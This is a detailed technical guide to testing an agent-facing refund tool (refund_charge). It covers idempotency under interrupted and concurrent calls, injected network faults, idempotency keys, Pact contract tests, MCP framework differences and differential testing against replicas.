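The same technique applies when a refund_charge call times out. If the balance was 50 and the refund was for 20, the harness should keep both 50 and 30 as possible balances until it observes which is correct. Choosing one at the timeout would produce false alarms or hide real faults.

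### Stopping partway and starting again

Chef, a program that configures servers, runs scripts repeatedly to keep each machine in its intended state, so the scripts need to be idempotent. In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* (2013), Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues tested public packages of these scripts, known as cookbooks. In each test they stopped a script after one of its tasks, restarted it from the beginning in the same container, and recorded the state before and after every task. A task failed if it succeeded once and then returned an error or made a conflicting change on a later run.

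The 3,671 test cases revealed 263 non-idempotent tasks in 92 of 298 cookbooks, or 31%. But the 298 include up to ten versions of some popular cookbooks, and only 161 are distinct. Six cookbooks account for 31 of the 92 affected versions. Counting only the latest version of each cookbook, the published figures imply that 63 of 161, or 39%, had a non-idempotent task. The sample favoured popular cookbooks and deliberately included many with free-form scripts, so neither percentage is a good estimate of the rate among Chef cookbooks in general.

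Only 90 of the 263 tasks were free-form scripts. Most of the rest used Chef's built-in task types, whose implementations are supposed to be idempotent. Tasks that are idempotent separately can still interfere with each other, and the cookbook for the web server Tomcat shows how. Its script has 25 tasks, three of which matter here:

- Task 16 copies configuration files as the user "tomcat", but only if a certain settings file does not exist.
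- Task 21 rewrites one of the copied files as the administrator, who becomes its owner.
- Task 23 creates the settings file.

If the script stops after task 21 or 22 and starts again, task 16 tries to overwrite a file that "tomcat" no longer owns, and fails. Task 16 does not fail if the script stops earlier, because the ownership has not changed yet, or later, because the settings file then exists and the script skips the task. Only two of the 23 test sequences failed, and running the whole script twice would not have revealed the problem.

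A tester should therefore interrupt a tool after each of its internal steps and then repeat the call. For refund_charge, the important times to interrupt are after the payment and after each change to the shop's records.

### Concurrent calls

So far, each call has finished before the next began. Suppose instead that two 20-dollar refunds with different keys arrive at the same time for a charge with a balance of 50 dollars. If both calls read the balance before either changes it, each calculates a new balance of 30 dollars and saves it. The customer receives 40 dollars, but the balance is 30 when it should be 10.

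The usual standard for concurrent calls is linearizability. Overlapping calls must give the same results as if they had run one at a time in some order, and a call that finished before another began must come first in that order. To check this, the harness records when each call starts and ends, then runs the possible orders on the state model. Here, either order leaves a balance of 10, so a final reading of 30 fails the check. The number of possible orders grows from two for two overlapping calls to 3,628,800 for ten, so short bursts of calls are much easier to check.

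The harder part is getting the calls to overlap in the way that causes the fault. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), control the order in which a program's threads (the parts that run concurrently) take their steps. Their scheduler works as follows:

1. Give the threads random priorities.
2. Always run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.
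3. At d − 1 randomly chosen steps, move the running thread's priority below the initial priorities of all the threads.

Here d is the depth of the fault, the smallest number of ordering conditions that is enough to trigger it. The lost balance update has depth 2, because each call must read the balance before the other saves it. For a program with at most n threads and k steps in total, each run finds a fault of depth d with probability at least

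1/(n·k^(d−1))

The factor 1/n comes from giving the right thread the lowest priority, and each factor 1/k from changing a priority at the right step.

If each of the two refund calls takes ten steps, then n = 2, k = 20 and d = 2. Each run has at least a 1/40, or 2.5%, chance of finding the fault, so 182 independent runs find it with a probability of at least 99%. The actual chance per run is often higher. For example, if changing the priority at any of five steps would expose the fault, the chance is 5/20, or 25%.

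Burckhardt and colleagues saw a much larger gap between the bound and the observed rate in Dryad, a system for distributed computing. With five threads, 9,631 steps and a fault of depth 2, the bound is about 1 in 48,000, but their scheduler found the fault in 16.4% of runs. Ordinary stress testing did not trigger it in a million runs. The bound applies to one set of inputs, so the tester still has to choose calls that can conflict.

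The ShardStore team used two programs to test concurrent operations. One tries every ordering of steps in small, critical pieces of code. The other chooses orderings at random, partly with Burckhardt and colleagues' algorithm, because even a fairly small test of the full system has tens of thousands of steps. The exhaustive program found a fault in which one job wrote new data to disk and, before it recorded the location, a clean-up job deleted the data as unused. The team fixed this by locking that part of the disk until the location was recorded.

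A tester without access to the server can choose when to send each call, but not how the server schedules its threads. In their other experiment, Weiss and colleagues studied an occasional error in shipping fees in Magento, an online shop system. Unguided replays reproduced the error 3.6% of the time. The rate rose to 41.2% when the researchers selected the schedules in which the critical actions overlapped most.

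### A list of failures to inject

Networks occasionally lose requests, delay them or deliver them twice. *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (2026) notes that a tool that wrongly repeats an effect might do so only once in 10,000 calls, because the fault appears only when the network delivers a request twice. The harness should therefore cause such failures deliberately rather than wait for them.

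*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) provides a good list of failures to inject. Li's benchmark, LIMBO, has AI agents work with six simulated services and counts the effects that actually occur. Li injected 12 kinds of fault, grouped below. The last column gives the result refund_charge should produce if the caller repeats the request with the same key until it receives a definite answer.

| Fault | The caller receives | What happened | Required in total |
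|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | Never executed | One refund |
| Lost response | Timeout | Executed | One refund |
| Request delayed by 90 seconds | Timeout | Executes later | One refund |
| Request delayed by between 40 seconds and 2 hours | Timeout | Executes later | One refund |
| Server error before execution | Error 500 | Never executed | One refund |
| Server error after execution | Error 500 | Executed | One refund |
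| Interrupted batch | Timeout | First half executed | Each item once |
| Double delivery | Success | Executed twice | One refund |
| Brief outage, or too many requests | Request to retry later | Never executed | One refund after the retry |
| Lasting outage | Repeated errors | Never executed | No refund |
| Renamed argument | Error 400 | Never executed | One refund after correction |

The harness should inject these faults both between the agent and the tool and between the tool and the processor. refund_charge doesn't process batches, but a crash after the payment but before the tool updates its records has a similar effect.

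The comparison with the state model has to allow for injected faults without becoming too lenient. After a simulated disk failure, Bornholt and colleagues allowed a read to return no data, but never the wrong data. They also ran the tests without injected faults to catch bugs that the relaxed rule might hide. Similarly, if the processor's response is lost, refund_charge should be allowed to report that the outcome is unknown, but never to report success or failure incorrectly.

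Tests of repeated refunds should also use amounts of no more than half the balance, because a larger refund could hide a missing check of the idempotency key. After a refund of 30 on a balance of 50, the remaining 20 cannot cover a second refund, so the service may refuse it even without the check. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a study of agents' actions under injected faults, reports a similar problem. Each of three simpler designs repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials with lost or delayed responses, while the full design repeated none. The simpler designs avoided some repeats only because the first action had changed the state so that the service refused the second.

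### Why checking before a retry is not enough

After a timeout, a careful caller checks whether the refund exists before trying again. This works if the request has already executed. If the check finds nothing, the caller can't tell whether the request never arrived or is still waiting in a queue.

Li proves that no amount of checking solves this problem. Suppose a request without a key times out, and a completed change takes time λ to appear in a lookup. Any strategy that always completes the task within time T of the timeout when the original request never executes will always cause a duplicate if the original executes more than T + λ after the timeout.

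The proof compares the two situations. If the original request never executes, only a new request can complete the task, so the strategy must send one by t₀ + T. If the original is still in flight, the agent observes exactly the same things up to that moment, so it sends the new request at the same time, and both requests eventually execute. For example, an agent that looks for the refund after 30 seconds, finds nothing and immediately retries will pay twice if the original goes through after 90 seconds.

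Waiting helps only if there is a known limit, Δ, on how long a request can stay in flight. The caller can then wait Δ + λ before checking. In LIMBO, with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the correct number of effects in 99% of cases. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour gave the correct number in only 84%. A provider that offers no keys should therefore declare Δ. The tester can check the declared limit by holding a request for longer than Δ, releasing it, and confirming that the service refuses it.

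In a second proposition, Li gives conditions under which keys solve the problem. Suppose a service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If a caller repeats a request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, the service executes the request exactly once. All copies of the request share one key, so at most one can take effect, and the acknowledgement shows that one did.

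The experiments support this. At first, only a few of LIMBO's tools accepted keys. When Li added keys to every write that was not already idempotent and changed nothing else, the rate of duplicates across four models fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. With delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key for the retry.

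This is a good reason to make the key a required argument. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface, but the schema for its MCP version makes the key optional. An agent can therefore make a valid purchase request that it cannot safely repeat. refund_charge should reject a call without a key, and the tests should include such a call.

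How the caller creates the key also affects the result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. If an agent recomputes such a key for a retry in the next interval, the key changes and the retry can repeat the action. Two intended refunds of the same amount on the same charge could also share a key if they fall in the same interval, and the customer would then receive only one. An agent should create one key for each intended refund and store it until the outcome is known.

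Because keys may expire, the longest possible time between the first attempt and the last retry must be shorter than the time the service keeps each key. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment systems, points out that the draft internet standard does not explain how clients can check this.

refund_charge keeps each key in its refund record, but this may not be enough. Suppose the server crashes after the processor has paid and before the tool has saved the record. If the processor forgets keys after 24 hours, a retry on the second day pays again. A test with a stand-in for the processor can move the clock to just before and just after the limit.

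### Two refunds under one key

The in-flight defect in refund_charge breaks the first condition of Li's second proposition. The tool's code works like this:

```
refund_charge(c, a, k):
    if a refund record with key k exists:
        return its confirmation
    if a is not positive or exceeds the balance of c:
        return an error
    ask the processor to refund a on c under k
    if the processor refuses:
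        return an error
    add the refund record and lower the balance by a
    return the confirmation
```

The tool saves the key only after the payment. Suppose the processor has the same weakness and recognises a key only after completing the refund for that key. If a second request arrives while the first is still being processed, neither system recognises the repeat.

An agent can cause this without doing anything wrong. For example, its client times out after 30 seconds, and the agent repeats the call with the same key. The original request is still running, so the customer receives two refunds. A single call can have the same result if the network delivers the request twice in quick succession.

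The tester can reproduce the fault by placing a program between the tool and the processor that holds requests and releases them together. For a charge with a balance of 2 dollars, the shortest failing sequence has two overlapping calls:

| Step | Event | Records under k1 | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call A asks for a refund of 1 dollar under k1; the harness holds its request to the processor | 0 | 0 |
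| 2 | Call B, with the same arguments, finds no record and sends its own request | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The harness releases both requests, and both calls finish | 2 | 2 dollars |

A single call works correctly. Two successive calls also work, because the second finds the record left by the first. The starting balance must be at least 2 dollars to leave room for the second payment. The release may need several attempts, because the processor could complete one refund before starting the other.

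All 12 of the earlier checks can pass on this tool, because each of them waits for one call to finish before starting the next. The test suite therefore needs another:

| No. | Situation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Overlapping valid requests with the same arguments and key | One new refund record; b′ = b − a; m′ = m + a; every call returns the same confirmation |

This is linearizability applied to the state model. Whichever request comes first, the other is a repeat.

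The obvious fix is to claim the key before paying. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which the database accepts each request ID only once, and the server inserts the ID in the same transaction as the effect. A concurrent duplicate waits for the first transaction to finish. If the first succeeds, the duplicate returns the receipt from the first. If the first fails, the database removes the ID and the duplicate may proceed.

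For refund_charge this would not be enough, because the payment happens outside the shop's database. If the server crashes while the processor is working, the database removes the key but the payment continues, so a retry could start a second payment. The tool should instead save a pending refund record before it contacts the processor, and delete that record only if the processor definitely refuses.

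The tool also has to resolve any pending records after a restart. Otherwise, if it crashes before the request reaches the processor, the customer gets no refund and every repeat finds a record that never completes. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* switched off crash recovery in the full design but kept the protection against duplicates. The system still avoided repeated effects, but it no longer resolved uncertain outcomes.

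Asking the processor whether the payment exists does not fully solve the problem, because the processor may find no payment while the request is still in flight. The tool can safely resend the request only if the processor claims keys before it pays, or the processor's declared limit on in-flight time has passed. The tester should therefore run the failing sequence once more with a server crash between steps 1 and 2. The customer must receive exactly one refund, and a repeat under k1 must eventually return that refund's confirmation.

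## Testing against the expectations of callers

The 13 checks for refund_charge all come from its declaration. But a program that calls the tool may depend on details the declaration leaves out, such as the exact text of a status field. A change to such a detail can break the caller even if the tool still does everything it declares. Consumer-driven contract tests catch changes of this kind by checking the provider (the service that answers the call) against expectations that come from the developers of the consumer (the program that makes the call).

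### Checking only what the caller uses

*Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) explains the idea with a product search service. Each result contained a catalogue number, a name, a price, a manufacturer and a stock status. The provider got the stock status from an old inventory system that took a lot of resources to query, and no consumer used that field. Removing the field would still have broken every consumer, because each one validated the whole response against the provider's schema, which required it.

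Robinson's remedy is for each consumer to check only the fields it uses. A reseller's website needed the catalogue number, name and price, while an internal marketing application also needed the manufacturer. If the consumers give these checks to the provider, its developers can run them before a release and see which consumers a change would break. Robinson calls the combined expectations of all existing consumers a consumer-driven contract.

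Such a contract covers only the consumers the provider knows about. Robinson therefore limits the pattern to a single company or a closed community, where the provider has some influence over how consumers state their expectations. That would include a shop that runs both refund_charge and the agent that calls it, but not a public MCP server with thousands of unknown callers.

### How Pact works

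Pact is an open-source tool for writing and running these tests:

1. The consumer's developer describes an interaction, which consists of a request and the minimum response the consumer needs.
2. A test runs the consumer's real code against a mock provider, a stand-in that Pact supplies.
3. The mock compares the actual request with the expected one and, if they match, returns the described response. The test confirms that the consumer's code handled it correctly.
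4. Pact saves the interactions to a file.
5. The provider's developers have Pact replay each request against the real provider and compare the responses. A response may contain extra data, but it must contain everything in the file.

The file has to be generated by running the consumer's code. Pact's *FAQ* compares writing it by hand, or generating it from a schema, to "marking your own exam", because such a file wouldn't show that the consumer sends the requests in it or can handle the responses.

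Many requests only work if certain data already exists. The consumer's test names the required state, such as "charge ch_81 has a balance of 50", and the provider's developers write code that creates the data whenever a test uses that name. Pact's *Provider states* explains that this also lets the same request have different expected responses in different states. For example, a refund request with idempotency key k1 should produce a new refund if k1 is unused and return the original confirmation if k1 has already been used.

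Pact verifies each interaction in isolation, so it does not explore sequences of calls. The faulty version of refund_charge that checks only the latest refund for a used key would pass unless someone specified a state with two earlier refunds.

### When "refunded" becomes "pending"

Suppose the confirmation from refund_charge has three fields: a refund ID, an amount and a status. Without the MCP wrapping around the call, one complete interaction looks like this:

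```
given:
    charge ch_81 has a balance of 50
    key k1 is unused
    the processor accepts refunds

request:
    tool:       refund_charge
    charge_id:  "ch_81"
    amount:     20
    key:        "k1"

minimum response:
    refund_id:  any text
    amount:     exactly 20
    status:     exactly "refunded"
```

The consumer here is ordinary code in the shop's customer service application. This code reads each result before the agent continues. If the status is "refunded", the code closes the case. It treats any other status as a failure, creates a new key and calls the tool again.

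The tool's developer then notices that refunds take days to reach customers and changes the status to "pending", which is more accurate. The response is still valid because the schema requires only that the status be text. All 13 checks still pass, because the record, the balance and the payout are correct, and check 4 requires only that the confirmation identify the record and the amount. But the application now asks for a second refund under a new key, and then a third. The customer receives 40 dollars instead of 20 before the balance is too low for another refund.

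Pact catches the change when it replays the request and finds "pending" where the file requires "refunded", but only because the interaction specifies the exact value. Pact compares text exactly by default. Pact's *Matching* explains that if a developer matches a field by type instead, the provider passes with any value of that type.

*Practice what you Pact* (Vaz, 2026) recommends type matching wherever only the type matters. Vaz works on the MCP server of SmartBear, which sells a commercial version of Pact's broker. The company's AI assistant flagged exact matches in a draft of the server's tests. Type matching suits generated IDs, but here it would hide the fault. A better rule is to match exactly any value that the caller's code compares with something, and match the rest by type.

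Too many exact expectations can also make a contract test fail on harmless changes. Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests* gives the example of a service that limits usernames to 20 characters. If a consumer's contract expects a 21-character name to be rejected, the provider can't raise the limit to 50 without failing the test. For refund_charge, it is enough to test one refusal, such as a refund far above the balance, and the contract should require an error without specifying its wording.

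When a replay fails, either the provider or the consumer may need to change. Pact reports the failure to the provider even if the consumer's expectation is unreasonable, so the two teams have to talk. In this case the application should change first, because the declaration doesn't guarantee the word "refunded" and retrying with a fresh key after an unfamiliar status is reckless.

Pact's broker, a server that stores the files and the results of the replays, helps with the order of release. Suppose version 9 of the application accepts either status:

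| Application | Tool | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8, needs "refunded" | Version 14, returns "refunded" | Passes |
| Version 8, needs "refunded" | Version 15, returns "pending" | Fails |
| Version 9, accepts either | Version 14, returns "refunded" | Passes |
| Version 9, accepts either | Version 15, returns "pending" | Passes |

Each team reports its deployments to the broker. Before a release, the can-i-deploy command uses these records to check whether the new version has passed with the versions in production, as Pact's *Can I Deploy* describes. While version 8 of the application is running, the command blocks version 15 of the tool but allows version 9 of the application. Once version 9 has replaced version 8, the command allows version 15 of the tool. The developers of version 9 should test its code with both statuses, because the mock has only one example response for each interaction.

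None of this stops a change to another company's tool, because its provider does not consult the shop's broker. But the shop can replay its expectations regularly and learn of a change soon after it happens. It would have to set up the test data through the provider's interface, which is one reason Pact's developers consider Pact poorly suited to public services.

Vaz's tests cover a different pair of programs. The consumer is SmartBear's MCP server, and the provider is the web service it calls, which has more than 40 endpoints. The equivalent for the shop would be a contract between refund_charge and the payment processor. That contract could reveal a change in the processor's responses, but not a change that breaks the agent.

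### When the caller is a language model

The application's code treats "pending" the same way every time, but a language model has no fixed code that defines its expectations. It chooses arguments from the tool's description, the schema and the conversation, and may choose differently on the next run. When a tool returns "pending", the model might correctly tell the customer to wait, or it might try again. A passing test against a mock shows only that the model handled that response correctly once, with that prompt.

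When the caller is a model, the tool's description also becomes part of the interface, so the contract should cover its text. Suppose the provider shortens the description of refund_charge and drops the instruction to reuse the key when repeating a request. The schema, responses and effects stay the same, so ordinary programs are unaffected, but a model may start creating a new key for every attempt.

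Testers can get expectations from three other places.

mcpact, a testing program for MCP servers, checks a server against the expectations of an application's developer. The developer writes a file that lists each tool's arguments, words that its description must contain, and sample calls with the required responses. mcpact can also compare a server with an earlier snapshot and report removed tools or changed argument types. It would catch the missing instruction about keys if the developer had listed the right words. But the developer sets the standard, and nothing connects the file to what the model does. A more direct test is to run the model many times on the same tasks with the old and the new description, and compare how often it reuses the key after a timeout.

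mcpharness, a Go library, records real MCP sessions for use in regression tests. The recordings contain the arguments that models send, including odd ones a developer would not think of. They also contain everything the tool returned but don't show which parts the model used, so a field like Robinson's unused stock status looks essential. As with contracts inferred from traces, it is safer to reuse only the requests and take the expected results from the declaration.

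The **client framework**, the library that connects a model to MCP servers, has fixed code that decides which part of a result the model receives. Some of its requirements are easy to find. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, found that PydanticAI uses the protocol's error flag to choose between a retry and a failure, and that the code editor VS Code uses a resource's address and media type to open images. But frameworks differ, and each may change with a new version, so one framework's requirements are a poor guide to another's.

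I would not choose only one of these sources.

 
The developer's expectations suit the application's fixed code, recordings supply realistic requests, and the framework determines what reaches the model.

### One valid result in four frameworks

An MCP result can contain text, a separate structured value, images or other rich content, and a flag that marks an error. Patodiya tested what happens to these parts after a client has decoded a valid result. The study gave 18 prepared results to four Python frameworks and recorded what each passed to the application, to the model interface and, where possible, to the model provider. It called no model. For each result, a check specified what a consumer needed and where it would look. The table covers the 14 main cases:

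| Framework | Structured values kept for the application | Structured values kept for the model | Rich content kept | Error flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | Kept |
| LangChain MCP Adapters | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 | Kept as a message status |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 8 | Missing from the request to the model provider |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 | Kept for the application, missing for the model |

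In 13 of the 14 cases, at least one framework met the requirement at a stage where another did not. But the requirements were strict. A structured value counted as kept only if it stayed in its own field, so Microsoft's framework scored zero because it turned such values into text, even though a program might still parse that text. Most of OpenAI's failures with rich content came from empty optional fields that the framework had added. If a consumer treats empty and missing fields as the same, OpenAI's score rises from 1 of 8 to 7 of 8.

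A program that reads values out of the text can get them wrong. Across 96 readings, a program that looked only in the structured field got the right answer 49 times. A program that also parsed the text when the field was missing got it right 74 times, but it returned five wrong values and nine values that the original field did not contain.

A program can get a wrong value when the structured part of a result and its text disagree. In one prepared result, the structured part contained the decision "deny" and the text contained "allow". With the default settings of OpenAI's framework, a program reading what the model would receive got "allow". With the setting for structured content switched on, it got "deny". A similar option in LangChain passed on both values, so the program could at least detect the conflict.

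The same could happen to refund_charge if its developer changed the structured status to "pending" but left "Refund complete" in the text, so the tests should check that the status and the text agree. An error message should state in words whether anything changed, because the model may never receive the error flag.

Patodiya also tested the checking program by planting 12 faults. The program missed one, in which two resources had swapped texts. After a repair, it caught all 12 faults in a new set, and the number of differences it found between the frameworks rose from 11 to 13. Anyone building a similar harness should test it with a few planted faults before trusting a pass.

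The study used invented results and an older revision of the protocol, so it does not show how often these losses occur in practice or whether they change a model's decisions. However, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge in their August 2026 roadmap that a server's developer cannot know which form of a result a client will show the model, and they plan to standardise on one clear contract.

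### Three meanings of conformance

A provider may describe a tool as conformant after any of three quite different tests:

| What conforms | What the test compares | A failure in refund_charge |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol messages | Messages with the MCP specification | The server's reply has the wrong request ID |
| Response shape and content | Responses with a schema or a caller's needs | The status changes to "pending" |
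| Effects | Observed changes and contacts with the declaration | The tool sends a customer's address to an analytics company |

The official MCP conformance suite tests protocol messages, not whether a tool does its task correctly, such as refunding the right amount. According to Carleton (2026), one of the protocol's core maintainers, the July 2026 revision was the first to require conformance tests for changes to the specification. The Model Context Protocol proposal applies this requirement to behaviour that the other side can observe, such as messages and HTTP status codes, and exempts implementation internals. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, to have a pass rate of 100% for the top tier and 80% for the second.

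Even for messages, passing every test leaves gaps. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the specification's schema with the data types in the official Python and TypeScript SDKs, and used a language model to look for rules in the specification's prose that the SDKs lacked. They then tried to confirm each suspected gap by reading more of the code or sending the SDK input it should reject. For example, the specification limits one priority setting to values from 0 to 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1,001.

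The Python SDK had 13 confirmed gaps and the TypeScript SDK had 19. Both had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite, which exposed none of these gaps. The suite mainly sends valid messages, and a client built with the same SDK may reject an invalid message before sending it.

Some gaps in these SDKs also appear in the servers built with them. All 32 public servers that Sun and colleagues tested accepted malformed web addresses in two descriptive fields. But 15 of the 21 servers that supported resource requests rejected requests with a malformed address, so some servers add their own checks.

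### Adding effects to each interaction

An ordinary contract test compares only responses. The version of refund_charge that contacts an analytics company and the one that overpays refunds in yen both pass, because each returns the confirmation the caller expects. Pact's documentation states that "a contract test does not check for side effects" and leaves them to the provider's own functional tests.

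Collecting more expectations from callers would not limit a tool's effects, because each caller lists what it needs and is unlikely to add that the tool must not contact an analytics company. Pact can safely allow extra data in a response because the caller can ignore it. Allowing extra effects is not safe, since a customer can't ignore the disclosure of their address. The limit on effects therefore has to come from the tool's declaration.

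The tester can add that limit to the interaction shown earlier:

```
must happen:
    one new refund record for ch_81, amount 20, key k1
    balance of ch_81 goes from 50 to 30
    the processor pays out 20 under k1

may also happen:
    further requests to the processor under k1

nothing else may change, outside the ignored locations
no other system may be contacted
```

The code that sets up provider states is a convenient place to run the comparison. According to Pact's documentation, this code is a function with a flag for set-up in the Go library, so it can run both before and after the interaction. Before the request, the function creates the charge and starts recording effects, as in the earlier tests. Afterwards, it stops recording and compares the observed effects with the two lists, while Pact compares the response with the file.

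The build should fail if either comparison fails, and the harness should report the two separately. The analytics fault causes only the effects comparison to fail, and the changed status causes only the response comparison to fail. mcpact has hooks that run a script before and after a tool's tests, but a comparison placed there would cover all of the tool's sample calls together. A tester would have to split up the calls to find which one caused a change.

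## Comparing a tool with a replica

In differential testing, the expected result comes from a second program, whereas in the tests so far someone had to work it out from the declaration or a caller's needs. The tester gives both programs the same input and investigates where their results differ. William McKeeman described the method in a 1998 article, *Differential Testing for Software*. The method saves work when a full result is tedious to specify, such as every field in a payment processor's reply. But it detects only differences. If two versions of refund_charge both send customers' addresses to an analytics company, the comparison passes, so the tester still needs the checks against the declaration.

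### Choosing what to compare with

| Compared with | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the tool | Finding unintended changes in a release | Both versions may contain the same fault |
| A second implementation | Finding faults in either program | Costs a lot to write, and both developers may make the same mistake |
| An emulator, a local imitation of a service | Fast runs, dangerous calls and injected failures | May behave differently from the service |
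| A reference model, a small program that predicts the state | Long sequences of calls | Leaves out details of the real system |
| Recorded responses | Checking a remote tool after the trusted version has gone | Covers only the recorded calls |

The shop that owns refund_charge can use a replica of the payment processor in two ways. To test a new version of the tool, it can run the old and new versions against the same replica, though this comparison can pass even when the replica is wrong. To test the replica, it can run one version of the tool against both the replica and the real processor's test account.

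*A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (Fagbola, 2026) compares two editions of a bank's central software. One ran as nine services and the other combined them into three, and both ran in an emulation of their Amazon cloud set-up. The editions produced the same outcomes and matching ledgers in all 47 financial cases. When the tests read data back, 230 of 231 results matched, and the one difference was associated with the emulated load balancer.

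Both editions use the same service code, so a wrong rule for posting transactions would produce the same wrong ledger in both. Fagbola therefore treated agreement between the editions and compliance with the bank's rules as separate questions. Fagbola also planted 16 faults in the combined edition. The edition's own checks caught ten, behavioural tests caught five more, and neither caught the last one.

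### Running the comparison

A comparison has five steps:

1. Put both sides in the same starting state.
2. Send both the same calls in the same order. The real processor and its copy will give the same charge different IDs, so the harness has to keep a table of matching IDs and translate between them.
3. Mask values that may legitimately differ, such as timestamps.
4. Compare the responses, then compare the changes and contacts that the harness recorded on each side.
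5. Reproduce each difference, shrink it, and work out which side is wrong.

In 2025, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues tested five Microsoft and Amazon storage and database services against their emulators in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*. They generated sequences of calls, sent them to each service and its emulator, and compared the responses and the stored data. They found differences in 94 of the 255 operations, or 37%.

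Comparing responses alone would have missed seven of the 98 distinct differences, because the responses matched but the stored data did not. For example, when a caller restored a deleted container of files, Microsoft's service brought the container back, while its emulator created an empty one and returned the same response. Another 44 differences affected both the response and the stored data.

When a real service and its emulator behave differently, the real service may be the one at fault. Microsoft's storage service lets a caller lock a file for 15 to 60 seconds. When Mazhar and colleagues asked for a far longer lock, the emulator rejected the request and the real service returned an internal error. The documented range showed that the real service was at fault.

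A tool's declaration should settle such questions. If it doesn't, as with the change from "refunded" to "pending", the tester has to find out whether any caller depends on the old behaviour.

### What masks hide, and how to measure noise

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether a tool still responds as it did when someone approved it. Before comparing two responses, the system removes 12 kinds of field by name, including timestamps, IDs, dates and cursors (markers for fetching the next page of results).

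This masking hid real faults, such as a missing cursor, without which an agent can't read past the first page. In one benchmark, the system had to pick the original tool out of five candidates with identical descriptions. It succeeded in 95.2% of cases with masking and 97.4% without. In the 20 cases that changed, masking had made 40 altered tools look identical to the original. Of these, 34 had lost a date, cursor or ID field, and the other six had wrong values in such fields.

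Masking is still necessary when responses contain random values. Chen and colleagues added ten random fields whose names were not on the list. Exact comparison then found the original in only 8.3% of cases, because no two responses were identical.

A mask can keep the useful part of a changing value. Suppose the processor's confirmation contains created_at and key_expires_at, the time when the processor will delete the idempotency key. The real processor sets key_expires_at to 24 hours after created_at, while the copy leaves it empty. A harness that removes every field ending in "_at" also removes this difference. If it instead replaces each time with the number of hours since created_at, key_expires_at becomes 24 in the real response and stays empty in the copy's.

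The tester can run the reference twice to find out how much a tool's responses vary from one run to the next. Diffy, a program that Twitter released in 2015, compares a new version of a service with two trusted copies and uses the differences between the copies to discount random differences in the new version's responses. When checking an agent's calls, Chen and colleagues similarly sent each call to the original server twice and ignored any value that differed between the two replies. However, a fault in an ignored value goes unnoticed.

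Repeat runs prevent many false alarms. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same calls to 59 real tools after a day, 12 tools gave different responses. Only four had changed by more than their usual variation, and the differences in two others came from problems in the test harness.

### ProbeID: comparing a tool with its recorded responses

ProbeID addresses the case in which someone replaces a tool but keeps its name, description and schema. It works as follows:

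1. When a person approves the tool, the system generates calls from its schema and stores them with the masked responses. These stored calls are the probes, and in the main study each tool had up to 512.
2. Later, the system secretly picks m probes at random and sends them to each candidate tool.
3. It scores how far each response is from the stored one and averages the scores for each candidate.
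4. It selects the candidate with the lowest average, but only if that average is low enough and clearly below the next one. Otherwise it abstains.

The score for a response runs from 0 to 1. A single value scores 0 if it matches and 1 if it does not. An object's score is the average over its fields, and a list's is the average over its positions, with 1 for anything missing. If one of three fields in a refund confirmation is wrong, the score is 1/3. The system scores the output, the status code and any observed state change separately, then combines them:

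d = 1 − (1 − d_output)(1 − d_status)(1 − d_state)

With an output score of 1/3, a state score of 1/2 and a matching status, d is 2/3.

A theorem gives the number of probes needed. Suppose there are N candidates, including the right one, and every wrong candidate's expected score is higher than the right one's by at least γ, called the margin. The system picks a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ if

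m > (2/γ²) ln(2N/δ)

The proof uses the fact that an average of many independent scores is rarely far from its expected value. If every candidate's average is within γ/2 of its expected value, the right tool has the lowest average. With two candidates, a margin of γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, 36 probes are enough. Ten candidates need 48, but reducing the margin to 0.1 with two candidates raises the number to 877. Faults that affect few responses therefore increase the number of probes much more than extra candidates do.

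The theorem assumes that the result of one probe does not affect the next. refund_charge violates this assumption, because each refund lowers the balance available for the next.

### How often altered tools pass

In practice there is often only one tool under a familiar name. ProbeID then accepts it if its average score is at most s + ε, where s is the average difference between two runs of the original and

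ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

With δ = 0.05, this allowance is 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 77 tools from four servers. They replaced the servers with altered versions, and ten of the altered tools gave an agent wrong values. At least some stored probes could reveal the change in eight of these tools. The table shows how often those eight passed, averaged over 1,000 random selections of probes per tool.

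| Probes | Accepted with exact comparison | Accepted with the partial score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 0% | 55.2% |
| 128 | 0% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% |

Exact comparison gives a response a score of 1 if anything in it differs. It did better than the partial score here because a faulty unit conversion changes only one field of a longer response, which raises the partial score only slightly. Exact comparison is better for tools that answer consistently, and the partial score is better for tools whose responses contain random values that masking does not remove. Neither method rejected any original or unaffected tool in this experiment.

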